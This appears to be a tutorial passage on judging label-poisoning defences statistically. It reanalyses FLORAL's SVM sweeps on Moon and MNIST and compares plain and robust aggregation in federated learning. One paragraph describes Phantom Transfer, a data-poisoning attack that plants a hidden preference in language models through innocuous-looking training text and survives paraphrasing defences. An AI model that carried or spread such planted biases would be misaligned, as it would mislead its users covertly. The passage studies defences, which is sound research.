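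Naming a few main comparisons in advance makes the correction milder. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses eight paired seeds and six main comparisons. Its test reverses the signs of the eight differences in every possible way, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. The first step of the Holm correction multiplies this by six, giving 0.047, just below the 0.05 threshold. With seven comparisons and eight seeds, no comparison could pass that step.

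The main comparison for FLORAL could be with the plain SVM at 10% poisoning, with all other results labelled exploratory. Tables should mark every method that cannot be distinguished from the best on the available data, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend. Bal and colleagues highlight only the highest average in each row.

### An interval for the crossing point

An experimenter who wants to know where one defence overtakes another can avoid testing each level separately by fitting a curve to the paired differences. Near the crossing point a straight line is often adequate:

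D(p) = a + bp,

where D is the first method's lead in percentage points and p is the poisoned fraction in per cent. The crossing point is −a/b. If a is −0.6 and b is 0.12, the first method trails by 0.6 points with no attack and takes the lead at 5% poisoning.

The uncertainty in the crossing point is roughly the half-width of the interval for D divided by the slope of D. If D is known to within 0.3 points near the crossing and the slope is 0.12, the uncertainty is 0.3/0.12, or 2.5 percentage points, so a crossing estimated at 5% could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. If the slope were half as steep, the range would be twice as wide. Two nearly parallel curves may have no measurable crossing point, even if their averages cross.

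A bootstrap can give a more exact interval. The experimenter resamples whole splits, keeping all the poisoning levels of a split together, then refits the line and records the new crossing point. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these values form the interval. Some resamples may produce no crossing within the tested range, and the experimenter should report how many.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a paired bootstrap for small improvements measured with few seeds, since many classical tests assume larger samples. However, because a bootstrap only resamples the original runs, it cannot add variation they lack. With five runs, it understates the variance of an average by a fifth. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with two runs, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 84% of the time in one setting and 73% in another.

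### When an average hides two outcomes

In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) trained a small quantum classifier to recognise attacks in network traffic. With clean labels, its accuracy across five initialisations averaged 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.0 percentage points. They then relabelled some of the attacks in the training data as harmless.

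| Attack labels flipped | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.5% | 8.0 |
| 5% | 86.8% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 90.2% | 8.8 |
| 15% | 76.4% | 0.8 |

Accuracy seems to improve as the poisoned fraction rises to 10%, but the standard deviation is 8 points, which gives a five-run interval of about ±10 points. The clean runs also fell into two groups, near 92% and near 75%, so their average of 85.5% doesn't represent any of the models. Moving one run from the lower group to the upper would raise that average by about 3.4 points. Plotting all five scores would be more informative than reporting an average with an interval, because the interval assumes a roughly normal distribution.

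At 15%, all five runs ended with similar accuracy despite different initialisations, so initialisation is unlikely to explain the drop. But all five used the same 170 flipped labels, and flipping a different 170 might do more or less damage.

Ajmal and colleagues also report that the poisoned model missed 38.7% of the attacks at this level, with a 95% interval from 33.3% to 44.5%. The interval reflects the uncertainty from testing one trained model on only 284 attacks, and does not include variation between training runs.

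### One run per condition

Repeating every condition can be too expensive, especially with large language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that uses innocuous-looking training text to make a model favour a target, such as the United Kingdom. They trained four models on data about four targets under six defence conditions, including a control that removed 10% of the data at random. Five runs of each combination would have cost too much, so they ran each of the 96 combinations once and averaged the 16 runs for each defence condition.

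The models named the target as their favourite in 55.7% of answers under the control and 35.9% under the strongest defence, which paraphrased all the training text. After training on clean data, the figure was 0.25%. The gap between 35.9% and 0.25% is far too large to be due to chance, so the pooled results support the conclusion that the attack still worked after paraphrasing, on average across these models and targets.

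Individual conditions are much less certain. For GPT-4.1 Mini and the United Kingdom, paraphrasing raised the attack's success from 36% to 52%, against the overall trend. Each figure comes from a single run, so we can't tell whether paraphrasing really helps the attack there or another run would reverse the result. The reported variance doesn't help, because it mixes chance variation between runs with real differences between models and targets. The 16 results also aren't independent draws from one population, so an ordinary confidence interval around their average would not apply to new models or targets.

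Pooling results across poisoning levels can also hide the point at which the ranking changes. For example, a defence that loses one point with no attack and gains one point at 25% poisoning has a pooled effect of zero. An experimenter with a limited budget can pool over splits or similar attacks, but should keep the poisoning levels separate. It also helps to repeat a few conditions five or more times, some at low poisoning and some at high. The experimenter can then estimate the variation between runs and use it to judge the conditions run only once.

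## Read the results: where FLORAL wins and where it loses

A sweep is a set of results at increasing attack strengths. In a sweep table, each row shows which method was most accurate against one attack, and each column shows how one method's accuracy changes as the attack grows.

*Wild Patterns* (2017) calls a plotted column a security evaluation curve. Researchers who study manipulated test inputs use a similar curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes that curve as one of the most useful diagnostics, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the main tool that should guide evaluations in that field.

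For manipulated inputs, the true accuracy curve can never rise as the attack gets stronger. It counts the test inputs that a single trained model still classifies correctly under every change up to a given size, and a larger limit includes all the smaller changes. Under label poisoning, accuracy can rise from one row to the next because each row needs a newly trained model and a different set of labels.

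### Moon with far-from-boundary flips

In their main sweep on the Moon dataset, Bal and colleagues flip the labels of points far from the decision boundary and use an SVM with C = 10 and γ = 1. The table gives accuracy at the end of training (Last), in per cent. NN is a small neural network, and NN-PGD is the same network trained adversarially against changed inputs instead of changed labels.

| Poisoned fraction | FLORAL | Plain SVM | K-LID | Curie | Relabelling | LN-SVM | NN | NN-PGD |
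|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 65.5 |

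With no attack, FLORAL is 0.2 points behind the plain SVM. It leads K-LID by 0.2 points at 5% and ties with K-LID and Curie at 10%. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. FLORAL then leads the next best method by 4.6 points at 15%, 1.2 at 20% and 4.7 at 25%.

The next best method is K-LID at 5%, NN-PGD at 15% and 20%, and relabelling at 25%. A defender has to choose one method before knowing the attack strength, so FLORAL's lead over the next best method at each strength understates its advantage over most individual rivals. For example, NN-PGD is 1.2 points behind FLORAL at 20% but 11.3 points behind at 25%.

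The Best column has a different winner in one poisoned row. At 10%, NN-PGD peaked at 92.7% and FLORAL at 92.4%.

### Three other attacks on Moon

Bal and colleagues also tested the alfa-tilt, alfa and LFA attacks, each with three different fractions of the labels poisoned. The clean results are the same as before because they involve no attack. In this table, a negative lead means FLORAL was behind its most accurate rival.

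| Attack | Poisoned fraction | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Most accurate rival | FLORAL's lead over that rival | Winner by Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa-tilt | 5% | 95.7 | 93.9 | LN-SVM, 95.6 | 0.1 | FLORAL |
| alfa-tilt | 10% | 92.8 | 88.6 | LN-SVM, 93.0 | −0.2 | FLORAL |
| alfa-tilt | 25% | 82.4 | 72.2 | Relabelling, 79.1 | 3.3 | FLORAL |
| alfa | 5% | 95.0 | 94.6 | Relabelling, 96.4 | −1.4 | Relabelling |
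| alfa | 10% | 90.2 | 89.3 | Relabelling, 95.4 | −5.2 | Relabelling |
| alfa | 25% | 76.3 | 75.0 | Plain SVM, 75.0 | 1.3 | FLORAL |
| LFA | 5% | 95.4 | 96.7 | Plain SVM, 96.7 | −1.3 | Plain SVM |
| LFA | 10% | 93.7 | 91.8 | LN-SVM, 93.8 | −0.1 | FLORAL |
| LFA | 25% | 90.3 | 82.2 | Relabelling, 90.6 | −0.3 | FLORAL |

Under LFA, the plain SVM has barely lost any accuracy at 5% and is 1.3 points ahead of FLORAL, but at 25% FLORAL is 8.1 points ahead of the SVM. FLORAL never has the highest final accuracy against LFA, because LN-SVM is slightly ahead of it at 10% and relabelling is slightly ahead at 25%. FLORAL does have the highest Best accuracy at both levels, with 94.3% and 92.2%.

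FLORAL has its largest deficit in these sweeps under the alfa attack, where it trails relabelling by 5.2 points at 10%. At 25%, relabelling has fallen to 74.0% and FLORAL leads, but its lead over the plain SVM is 1.3 points, far smaller than under the other attacks at that level.

FLORAL does well against alfa-tilt, especially in peak accuracy (Best). With 10% of the labels poisoned, it peaked at 97.1%, 3.1 points above the best rival's peak, but ended at 92.8%, just behind LN-SVM. With 25% poisoned, its accuracy fell from a peak of 89.3% to 82.4%.

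### Find the crossing point

Two methods swap order where the difference between their columns changes sign. The next table gives FLORAL's lead over the plain SVM on Moon, in percentage points.

| Attack | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from boundary | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| alfa-tilt | −0.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| alfa | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| LFA | −0.2 | −1.3 | 1.9 | 8.1 |

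Under LFA, the sign changes between 5% and 10%. If the lead changes steadily between two neighbouring levels p₁ and p₂, where it is D₁ and D₂, the crossing point is

p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) · |D₁| / (|D₁| + |D₂|).

For LFA this gives 5 + 5 × 1.3/3.2, or about 7%, which is 35 of Moon's 500 training labels. Bal and colleagues tested no poisoning levels between 5% and 10%, so we can conclude from the table only that the crossing probably lies in that range.

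Under the other three attacks, the accuracy gap between FLORAL and the SVM changes sign between 0% and 5%. For far-from-boundary flips, the formula gives a crossing at 0.9%, or four or five labels. This figure depends on the 0.2-point gap measured with no attack, and if the two methods are in fact equally accurate on clean data, there may be no crossing.

Noise can create extra crossings. With a different kernel setting (γ at 0.5 and C still at 10), FLORAL's lead over the SVM under far-from-boundary flips is −0.2 points at 0%, 0.3 at 5%, −0.4 at 10% and 8.7 at 25%. The sign changes three times, so the formula would give three crossing points, at about 2%, 7% and 11%. Because the first three differences are all smaller than half a point, it makes more sense to treat the methods as hard to separate up to 10% and FLORAL as well ahead by 25%.

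Two methods can also change places in opposite directions under different attacks. These are FLORAL's leads over relabelling:

| Attack | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa | 8.5 | −1.4 | −5.2 | 2.3 |
| LFA | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Under alfa, relabelling is better at 5% and 10%, and FLORAL is better at 25%. Under LFA, FLORAL is better at 5%, and the two are nearly equal at the higher levels. The attack strength at which one method overtakes another therefore applies only to that pair of methods and that attack. For example, "FLORAL wins above 20%" roughly describes how it compares with relabelling under alfa, but it would be wrong for LFA.

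### Other kernel settings

Changing the kernel settings also changes which method is most accurate. With γ at 0.5 and flips far from the boundary, FLORAL has the highest final accuracy when 5% or 25% of labels are flipped, but Curie leads at 10%, with 88.9% against FLORAL's 87.4%. At 25%, FLORAL leads the next best method by 7.7 points, a larger lead than with the main settings.

With C at 100 and γ at 10, FLORAL is not the sole leader in any row. It ties with several methods on clean data. Relabelling leads at 5%, LN-SVM at 10% and Curie at 25%. In the 25% row, Curie ends at 74.4% and FLORAL at 72.0%, and Curie's peak is also higher, at 76.0% against 74.0%.

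Bal and colleagues call both settings non-optimal and conclude that FLORAL is still superior, particularly at 25%. Their results support this for γ = 0.5 but not for γ = 10, where Curie does better on both measures. The weaker settings matter because a defender who tunes C and γ on poisoned labels may not find the best values.

### When accuracy rises with more poisoning

FLORAL's final accuracy under far-from-boundary flips was a point higher at 15% poisoning than at 10%, probably because of noise. Its peak accuracy was 92.4% at both levels, and the plain SVM's final accuracy fell by 7.7 points between the two levels.

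If FLORAL's figure for 10% is unusually low, its three-way tie there could be a lead. A straight line between its results at 5% and 15% would put its accuracy at 10% at about 94%, although accuracy need not fall in a straight line. If its figure for 15% is unusually high, the 4.6-point lead in that row is too large. Repeating the experiment at both levels with new splits would help to show whether either figure is unusual.

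Accuracy also rises with more poisoning in other results, which is a sign of noise. Under alfa-tilt at 5%, FLORAL's peak accuracy was 97.2%, higher than its peak of 96.8% with no poisoning. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, a linear SVM's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 70.05% to 70.65% as random flips increased from 10% to 20%, a difference of 12 images out of 2,000. Their other main measure, macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, also rose, but it is calculated from the same predictions, so it doesn't independently confirm the improvement.

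Relabelling scored 88.1% on clean Moon data and 96.4% after alfa had poisoned 5% of the labels. A gain of 8.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that something besides the attack differed between the two conditions.

The kernel results also make the 88.1% look odd. On the same clean data, relabelling scored 95.2% with γ at 0.5 and 96.4% with C at 100 and γ at 10. Relabelling compares inputs before the SVM is trained, so the kernel settings should not affect which labels it changes. An experimenter who found such a figure should check the relabelled data and the settings before drawing conclusions.

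A sweep can also include a level at which every method should fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends making attacks on inputs so strong that they always succeed, and treats any failure of such an attack as a sign that it contains a mistake. For label poisoning with two classes, the experimenter can flip every training label. A classifier that was 97% accurate should then be about 3% accurate, because the training data contains no sign that the classes have been swapped. If a defence still scores well, correct labels have probably leaked into the experiment.

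### MNIST

On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, Bal and colleagues used two attacks: FLORAL's own rule for choosing flips, and alfa-tilt.

| Attack | Poisoned fraction | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Most accurate rival | FLORAL's lead over that rival | Winner by Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.1 | 99.2 | NN-PGD, 99.4 | −0.3 | NN-PGD |
| FLORAL's rule | 5% | 98.4 | 97.4 | NN, 98.2 | 0.2 | NN and NN-PGD |
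| FLORAL's rule | 10% | 97.8 | 92.0 | Relabelling, 97.7 | 0.1 | FLORAL |
| FLORAL's rule | 25% | 83.0 | 74.1 | Curie, 82.2 | 0.8 | Curie |
| alfa-tilt | 5% | 99.0 | 98.0 | Curie, 98.7 | 0.3 | FLORAL and NN |
| alfa-tilt | 10% | 98.2 | 97.0 | Relabelling, 97.8 | 0.4 | NN-PGD |
| alfa-tilt | 25% | 78.8 | 71.3 | NN-PGD, 75.4 | 3.4 | NN-PGD |

FLORAL has the highest final accuracy in every poisoned row, though its lead is less than a point in all but one. It has the highest peak accuracy outright only once. At 25% poisoning under FLORAL's rule, Curie had the highest peak, 88.7% against FLORAL's 85.3%, but then lost 6.5 points by the end of training and finished behind FLORAL.

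Under alfa-tilt, the neural networks have high peak accuracy but poor final accuracy. With 10% of the labels poisoned, NN-PGD peaked at 98.8% and ended at 90.9%, while FLORAL peaked at 98.4% and ended at 98.2%. Bal and colleagues write that FLORAL outperforms the baselines in all of this test's poisoned settings, which is true of final accuracy but not of peak accuracy.

They also compare FLORAL with RSRNN, another defence that uses clusters to filter out suspect points. They describe its performance on MNIST as comparable to FLORAL's, but in their own results RSRNN's best was 69.2% on clean data, where FLORAL scored 99.1%. On clean Moon data, RSRNN's best was 68.8%. As with randomised smoothing, most of the gap existed before any attack, so we can learn little from the comparison about resistance to poisoning.

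### The assumed budget has its own crossing

Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on Moon with five assumed budgets, from 5 to 125, and with 0%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the labels poisoned. As they expected, their graphs show that FLORAL did best with a small assumed budget when the labels were clean. Larger assumed budgets did better as the real poisoning increased.

This reversal is between two settings of one defence, so it affects how to configure the defence. A reversal between two methods, such as FLORAL and the plain SVM under LFA, affects whether to use the defence at all. One can occur without the other. For example, FLORAL could beat the SVM with every assumed budget and still need a different budget at each poisoned fraction.

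The two are hard to separate when a table reports only the best setting in each row, as Bal and colleagues did for FLORAL in the main Moon sweep. An invented example shows the effect.

| Poisoned fraction | FLORAL, small assumed budget | FLORAL, large assumed budget | Better of the two | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| 25% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

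The "better of the two" column combines two differently configured models, but a defender has to pick one. The column beats the rival in every row, so a table with only that column would show no reversal. However, the small-budget model loses to the rival at 25%, and the large-budget model loses to it with no attack.

FLORAL's small loss on clean Moon data, 0.2 points, was measured with whichever assumed budget suited clean data best. A defender who prepared for heavy poisoning would probably lose more. The graphs show the direction of this effect, but Bal and colleagues give no table of its exact size.

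### Does FLORAL win "consistently"?

The FLORAL paper's abstract claims that the method "consistently achieves higher robust accuracy under increasing attacker budgets". The discussion of the Moon results more cautiously claims higher accuracy in almost all settings. The sweeps with the main kernel settings contain 20 poisoned rows, 14 from Moon and six from MNIST. The table counts how often FLORAL had the highest final accuracy.

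| Poisoned fraction | Rows | FLORAL leads alone | FLORAL ties for first | Another method leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 15% and 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 1 | 6 |

By peak accuracy, FLORAL leads alone in 11 rows, ties in one and trails in eight. "Consistently" is too strong for either count if it means beating every rival. It better describes the comparison with the plain SVM, where FLORAL has higher final accuracy in 19 of the 20 rows. On IMDB, FLORAL also leads or ties for first in final accuracy at every poisoned fraction, mostly by small margins.

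Counting wins gives a lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of 4.7, so it helps to look at the larger gaps separately. The clearest pattern in these sweeps is that FLORAL's large wins come under heavier poisoning than its large losses. It leads its best rival by more than one point in six rows, all with at least 15% of the labels poisoned, and trails by more than one point in three rows, all with 10% or less.

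Bal and colleagues argue that FLORAL is the more general defence because it performs well across different attacks. They point out that Paudice and colleagues designed relabelling specifically against LFA, and that relabelling does poorly on clean data. The MNIST results also support their view. Under alfa-tilt, relabelling's accuracy fell from 97.8% at 10% poisoning to 52.6% at 25%, close to guessing, while FLORAL still scored 78.8%. FLORAL had no comparable drop, and it trailed the best method by more than two points in only one of the 20 rows.

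The argument about clean data is weaker because it relies on relabelling's 88.1% on Moon, and the results with other kernel settings cast doubt on that figure. On clean MNIST data, relabelling was only 1.4 points behind FLORAL. K-LID, another specialised defence, matched FLORAL's 96.6% on clean Moon data.

LN-SVM's clean result of 94.0% may also be lower than necessary. Bal and colleagues list values for μ, the error rate that LN-SVM assumes, starting at 5%. With μ at zero, LN-SVM makes no correction and is identical to the plain SVM, which scored 96.8%. If they used 5% or more on the clean data, LN-SVM lost accuracy by correcting for poisoned labels when there were none.

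## Vary two attack conditions at once: robust and plain averaging in federated learning

The sweeps on Moon, IMDB and MNIST show that the most accurate method can change with the poisoned fraction. In federated learning, the ranking can also depend on how much the clients' data differ. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, varied both conditions together and found that plain averaging, the undefended baseline, often beats the defences.

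### How the server combines updates

Some papers call the clients workers. Training repeats three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the workers.
2. Each worker uses its own data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and sends this update to the server.
3. The server combines the updates into one and applies it to the model.

The server does not receive the training examples, so it cannot delete or relabel suspect ones. It can only choose how to combine the workers' updates. Plain averaging adds the updates up and divides by the number of workers. A poisoned worker follows the same steps as the others but calculates its update from false labels.

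Peng and colleagues compared plain averaging with four robust rules, which limit the influence of unusual updates:

- Trimmed mean takes each parameter separately, drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. To guard against one poisoned worker, it drops one value at each end.
- FABA averages all the updates and discards the worker farthest from that average. It repeats this until it has discarded the assumed number of poisoned workers.
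- Centred clipping measures each update's distance from a reference point. It shortens any distance above a threshold to the threshold, then averages the results.
- LFighter, which was designed for label flipping, groups similar updates together and discards the smaller, denser groups.

Suppose nine workers send −0.1 for one parameter and the tenth sends 0.9. Plain averaging gives 0, so the parameter stays the same. If this is the only parameter, trimmed mean and FABA both drop the 0.9 and give −0.1. Centred clipping, with a reference point of 0 and a threshold of 0.2, gives −0.07.

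The server can't tell from the ten numbers it receives whether the tenth worker is poisoned or honest. If the worker is poisoned, −0.1 is the right answer. If it is honest and the only one with images of the digit 7, the right answer is 0, and the robust rules push the parameter in the wrong direction.

### Ten workers, one of them poisoned

In the main experiment, ten workers train a small network with two layers of 50 neurons on the MNIST digits. One worker is poisoned and changes each label b to 9 − b (a 7 becomes a 2) with probability p. Peng and colleagues tested p at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

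Here, p is the share of labels flipped on one worker. If all ten workers have the same number of images, p = 0.2 poisons 2% of all labels and p = 1 poisons 10%. The strongest attack in this experiment therefore poisons the same fraction of labels as the weakest attack on IMDB. Random splits can give workers different numbers of images, so the actual fractions may differ.

A poisoning rate of one worker in ten is plausible for a group of ten hospitals, but it is far above the rates that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical for large apps.

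The other condition is β, a setting of the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions. As β falls, workers go from having similar mixes of digits to having mostly one or two digits each. If each worker's mix is drawn from this distribution, the average chance that two images from the same worker show the same digit is (β + 1)/(10β + 1). This chance is 12% at β = 5, 55% at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.01.

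### The map of winners

With six values of each condition, the grid has 36 cells. The map of winners below shows the most accurate method in each cell and plain averaging's lead over the best robust rule, in percentage points. A negative number means the robust rule shown was more accurate.

| β | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plain, 0.12 | FABA, −0.13 | LFighter, −0.13 | LFighter, −0.12 | LFighter, −0.14 | LFighter, −0.22 |
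| 1 | Plain, 0.35 | Plain, 0.31 | FABA, −0.30 | LFighter, −0.36 | LFighter, −0.29 | LFighter, −0.09 |
| 0.1 | Plain, 0.03 | Plain, 1.10 | Plain, 1.50 | LFighter, −0.05 | LFighter, −1.55 | LFighter, −11.22 |
| 0.05 | Plain, 1.51 | Plain, 1.56 | Plain, 1.95 | Plain, 0.75 | FABA, −1.93 | FABA, −8.11 |
| 0.03 | Plain, 1.27 | Plain, 1.15 | Plain, 1.25 | Plain, 1.68 | Plain, 4.80 | LFighter, −10.84 |
| 0.01 | Plain, 2.92 | Plain, 2.76 | Plain, 2.80 | Plain, 3.17 | Plain, 0.77 | Plain, 2.27 |

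Plain averaging wins 21 cells, LFighter 11 and FABA four. Plain averaging's wins per row rise from one at the top to six at the bottom. The more the workers' data differ, the stronger the attack has to be before a robust rule wins.

The size of the gaps matters as much as the number of wins. At β = 5, plain averaging and the best robust rule differ by at most 0.22 percentage points, or 22 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. Sampling error in the test set alone could explain gaps that small, so that row has no clear winner. Across the whole grid, the gap is below half a point in 14 of the 36 cells. Plain averaging wins 17 of the other 22, but its three largest losses are by 8 to 11 points, while its largest win is by 4.8.

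A map of winners also doesn't show how the losing methods compare. Plain averaging beats trimmed mean in all 36 cells and centred clipping in 35. With no attack and β = 0.01, trimmed mean scores 80.1%, 14.5 points below plain averaging. The full accuracies should therefore appear alongside the map.

### When a stronger attack helps a robust rule

The row for β = 0.05 contains a large reversal. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the poisoned fraction calculated for workers with equal amounts of data.

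| p | Poisoned fraction | Plain averaging | FABA | LFighter | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 94.7 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 93.2 | 87.6 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 94.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 94.7 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 94.2 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 84.9 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 92.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 85.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 89.5 | 81.1 |

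Plain averaging beats FABA by 8.5 points at p = 0.6 but loses to it by 8.1 points at p = 1. Between these levels, plain averaging drops by 8.5 points and FABA gains 8.1, so both methods contribute to the reversal.

A likely explanation is that FABA has to discard one worker whether or not the attack is noticeable. At low p, the worker farthest from the average may be an honest one with unusual data. At high p, the false labels make the poisoned worker stand out, so FABA removes it. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so FABA's shortfall of eight or nine points is roughly what a model would lose by failing on one digit. Recording which worker FABA discards in each round and the accuracy on each digit would test this explanation.

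Discarding the poisoned worker can also harm the model. If that worker has nearly all the images of one digit, the model has little chance to learn the digit without it. This may be why none of the robust rules does well at β = 0.01, even when every label on the poisoned worker is false.

In every row, plain averaging's accuracy at p = 0.6 is within about a point of its accuracy with no attack. At β = 0.1 and below, its accuracy falls by 9 to 11 points between no attack and p = 1, and most of that drop comes after p = 0.6. An experimenter repeating the grid should therefore add levels between 0.6 and 1.

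### Compare the error bounds

Peng and colleagues also analysed when plain averaging should do better. Ideally, the server would use the average of the honest workers' updates, ȳ. The analysis compares how far each method can end up from ȳ, using four quantities:

- δ (delta) is the share of workers that are poisoned, here 0.1.
- ξ (xi) is the greatest distance between an honest worker's update and ȳ. It measures how much the honest workers' data differ.
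- A is the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's update and ȳ.
- ρ (rho) measures a robust rule's worst error as a multiple of ξ. A smaller ρ means a better rule.

Leave aside the random noise from training on small samples of data. If ỹ is the average of the poisoned updates, plain averaging gives

(1 − δ)ȳ + δỹ = ȳ + δ(ỹ − ȳ).

Its error is δ(ỹ − ȳ), which is at most δA. A robust rule's error is at most ρξ, by the definition of ρ.

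These errors recur in every round, so they can keep the model from settling where the honest workers' average gradient is zero. Peng and colleagues measure the resulting learning error by the squared length of that gradient, averaged over training. After long training, the bound on this error is proportional to δ²A² for plain averaging and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule, with the same constant, 15, in both cases. Plain averaging therefore has the smaller bound when

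δA < ρξ, or A < (ρ/δ)ξ.

The ten numbers from earlier show how small ρ can be. If the nine workers that sent −0.1 are all honest, their values are identical, so ξ is 0 and the rule has to return exactly −0.1. Suppose instead that the worker that sent 0.9 is honest and one of the others is poisoned. The honest average is then 0.011, but the rule receives the same numbers and still returns −0.1, an error of 0.111. The farthest honest value is 0.889 from the average, so ρ is at least 0.111/0.889, or 0.125.

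For small δ, the general limit is δ/(1 − 2δ), which is 0.125 when one worker in ten is poisoned. In that case, plain averaging has a smaller bound than even an ideal robust rule when A is below 1.25ξ (0.125/0.1 = 1.25).

The rules in the experiment have weaker guarantees than the ideal rule. Peng and colleagues prove the formulas used in the table, which is for nine honest workers and one poisoned worker.

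| Rule | Guaranteed ρ | Plain averaging has the smaller bound when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule | 0.125 | A < 1.25ξ |
| FABA | 0.29 | A < 2.9ξ |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | A < 11.3ξ |
| Centred clipping | 1.55 | A < 15.5ξ |

They do not derive a ρ for LFighter, the robust rule that won the most cells.

They also prove that no method that ignores the workers' identities can guarantee an error below δ²/8 times the smaller of A² and ξ². When A is no larger than about ξ, they call plain averaging "order-optimal", meaning that its bound has the same form as this limit. The constants, 15 in the bound and 1/8 in the limit, differ by a factor of 120, so another method could be considerably better without contradicting the theorem.

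The error bound also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't predict accuracy. The robust bound, ρ²ξ², does not depend on p, yet FABA's accuracy at β = 0.05 rose by 8.2 points when p went from 0.6 to 0.8. FABA can do much better than its worst case when it happens to discard the poisoned worker.

### Why false labels have a limited effect

The comparison requires A to be finite. For softmax regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a probability, this follows from the formula for the gradient. An example with pixel values a contributes

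(q_k − t_k) · a

to the gradient for class k. Here q_k is the model's probability for that class, and t_k is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. A false label moves the 1 to another class, but q_k − t_k still lies between −1 and 1. The example's whole gradient can therefore never be longer than 2‖a‖, whatever its label.

For MNIST's ten classes, Peng and colleagues show that A is at most 2√10 (about 6.3) times the length of the largest average image on any worker. In the extreme case where each honest worker has one digit that no other honest worker has, ξ is at least 0.8 times the length of the largest average image on any honest worker. If the poisoned worker's average image is no longer than that image, A is at most 7.9 times ξ. That ratio is low enough for plain averaging to have a smaller bound than trimmed mean or centred clipping, but not a smaller bound than FABA or an ideal rule.

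The measured values were more favourable. When each worker had data for only one digit, A and ξ stayed close throughout training for both softmax regression and the two-layer network. They were also close for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging was the most accurate method in all three cases.

A Byzantine attacker, who can send any update, has no such limit. If nine workers send −0.1, the tenth can send 100.9 to make the average 10. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that a single Byzantine attacker can corrupt plain averaging arbitrarily. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that Byzantine attacks can harm a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning can.

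Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, tested trimmed mean against such attackers. They split CIFAR-10 among 16 clients and varied the number of attackers the rule assumed (its assumed budget). In half the tests, four of the clients were attackers and sent random numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the clients' data were very different (a Dirichlet setting of 0.1) and when they were similar (a setting of 10).

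| Assumed attackers | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain averaging) | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers, plain averaging falls to 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The case for plain averaging under label poisoning therefore doesn't apply when an attacker controls the model updates directly.

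When there are no attackers, a robust rule built to tolerate seven lowers accuracy by 22.2 points if the clients' data differ and by 2.4 points if they are similar. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove a related result, that a robust rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it is built to tolerate.

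### Later experiments

The same group extended the comparison to networks without a server, where each participant combines its neighbours' models. In Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, the error bound for robust rules depends on the largest share of poisoned neighbours that any honest participant has, while the bound for a weighted average depends only on the poisoned share of the whole network.

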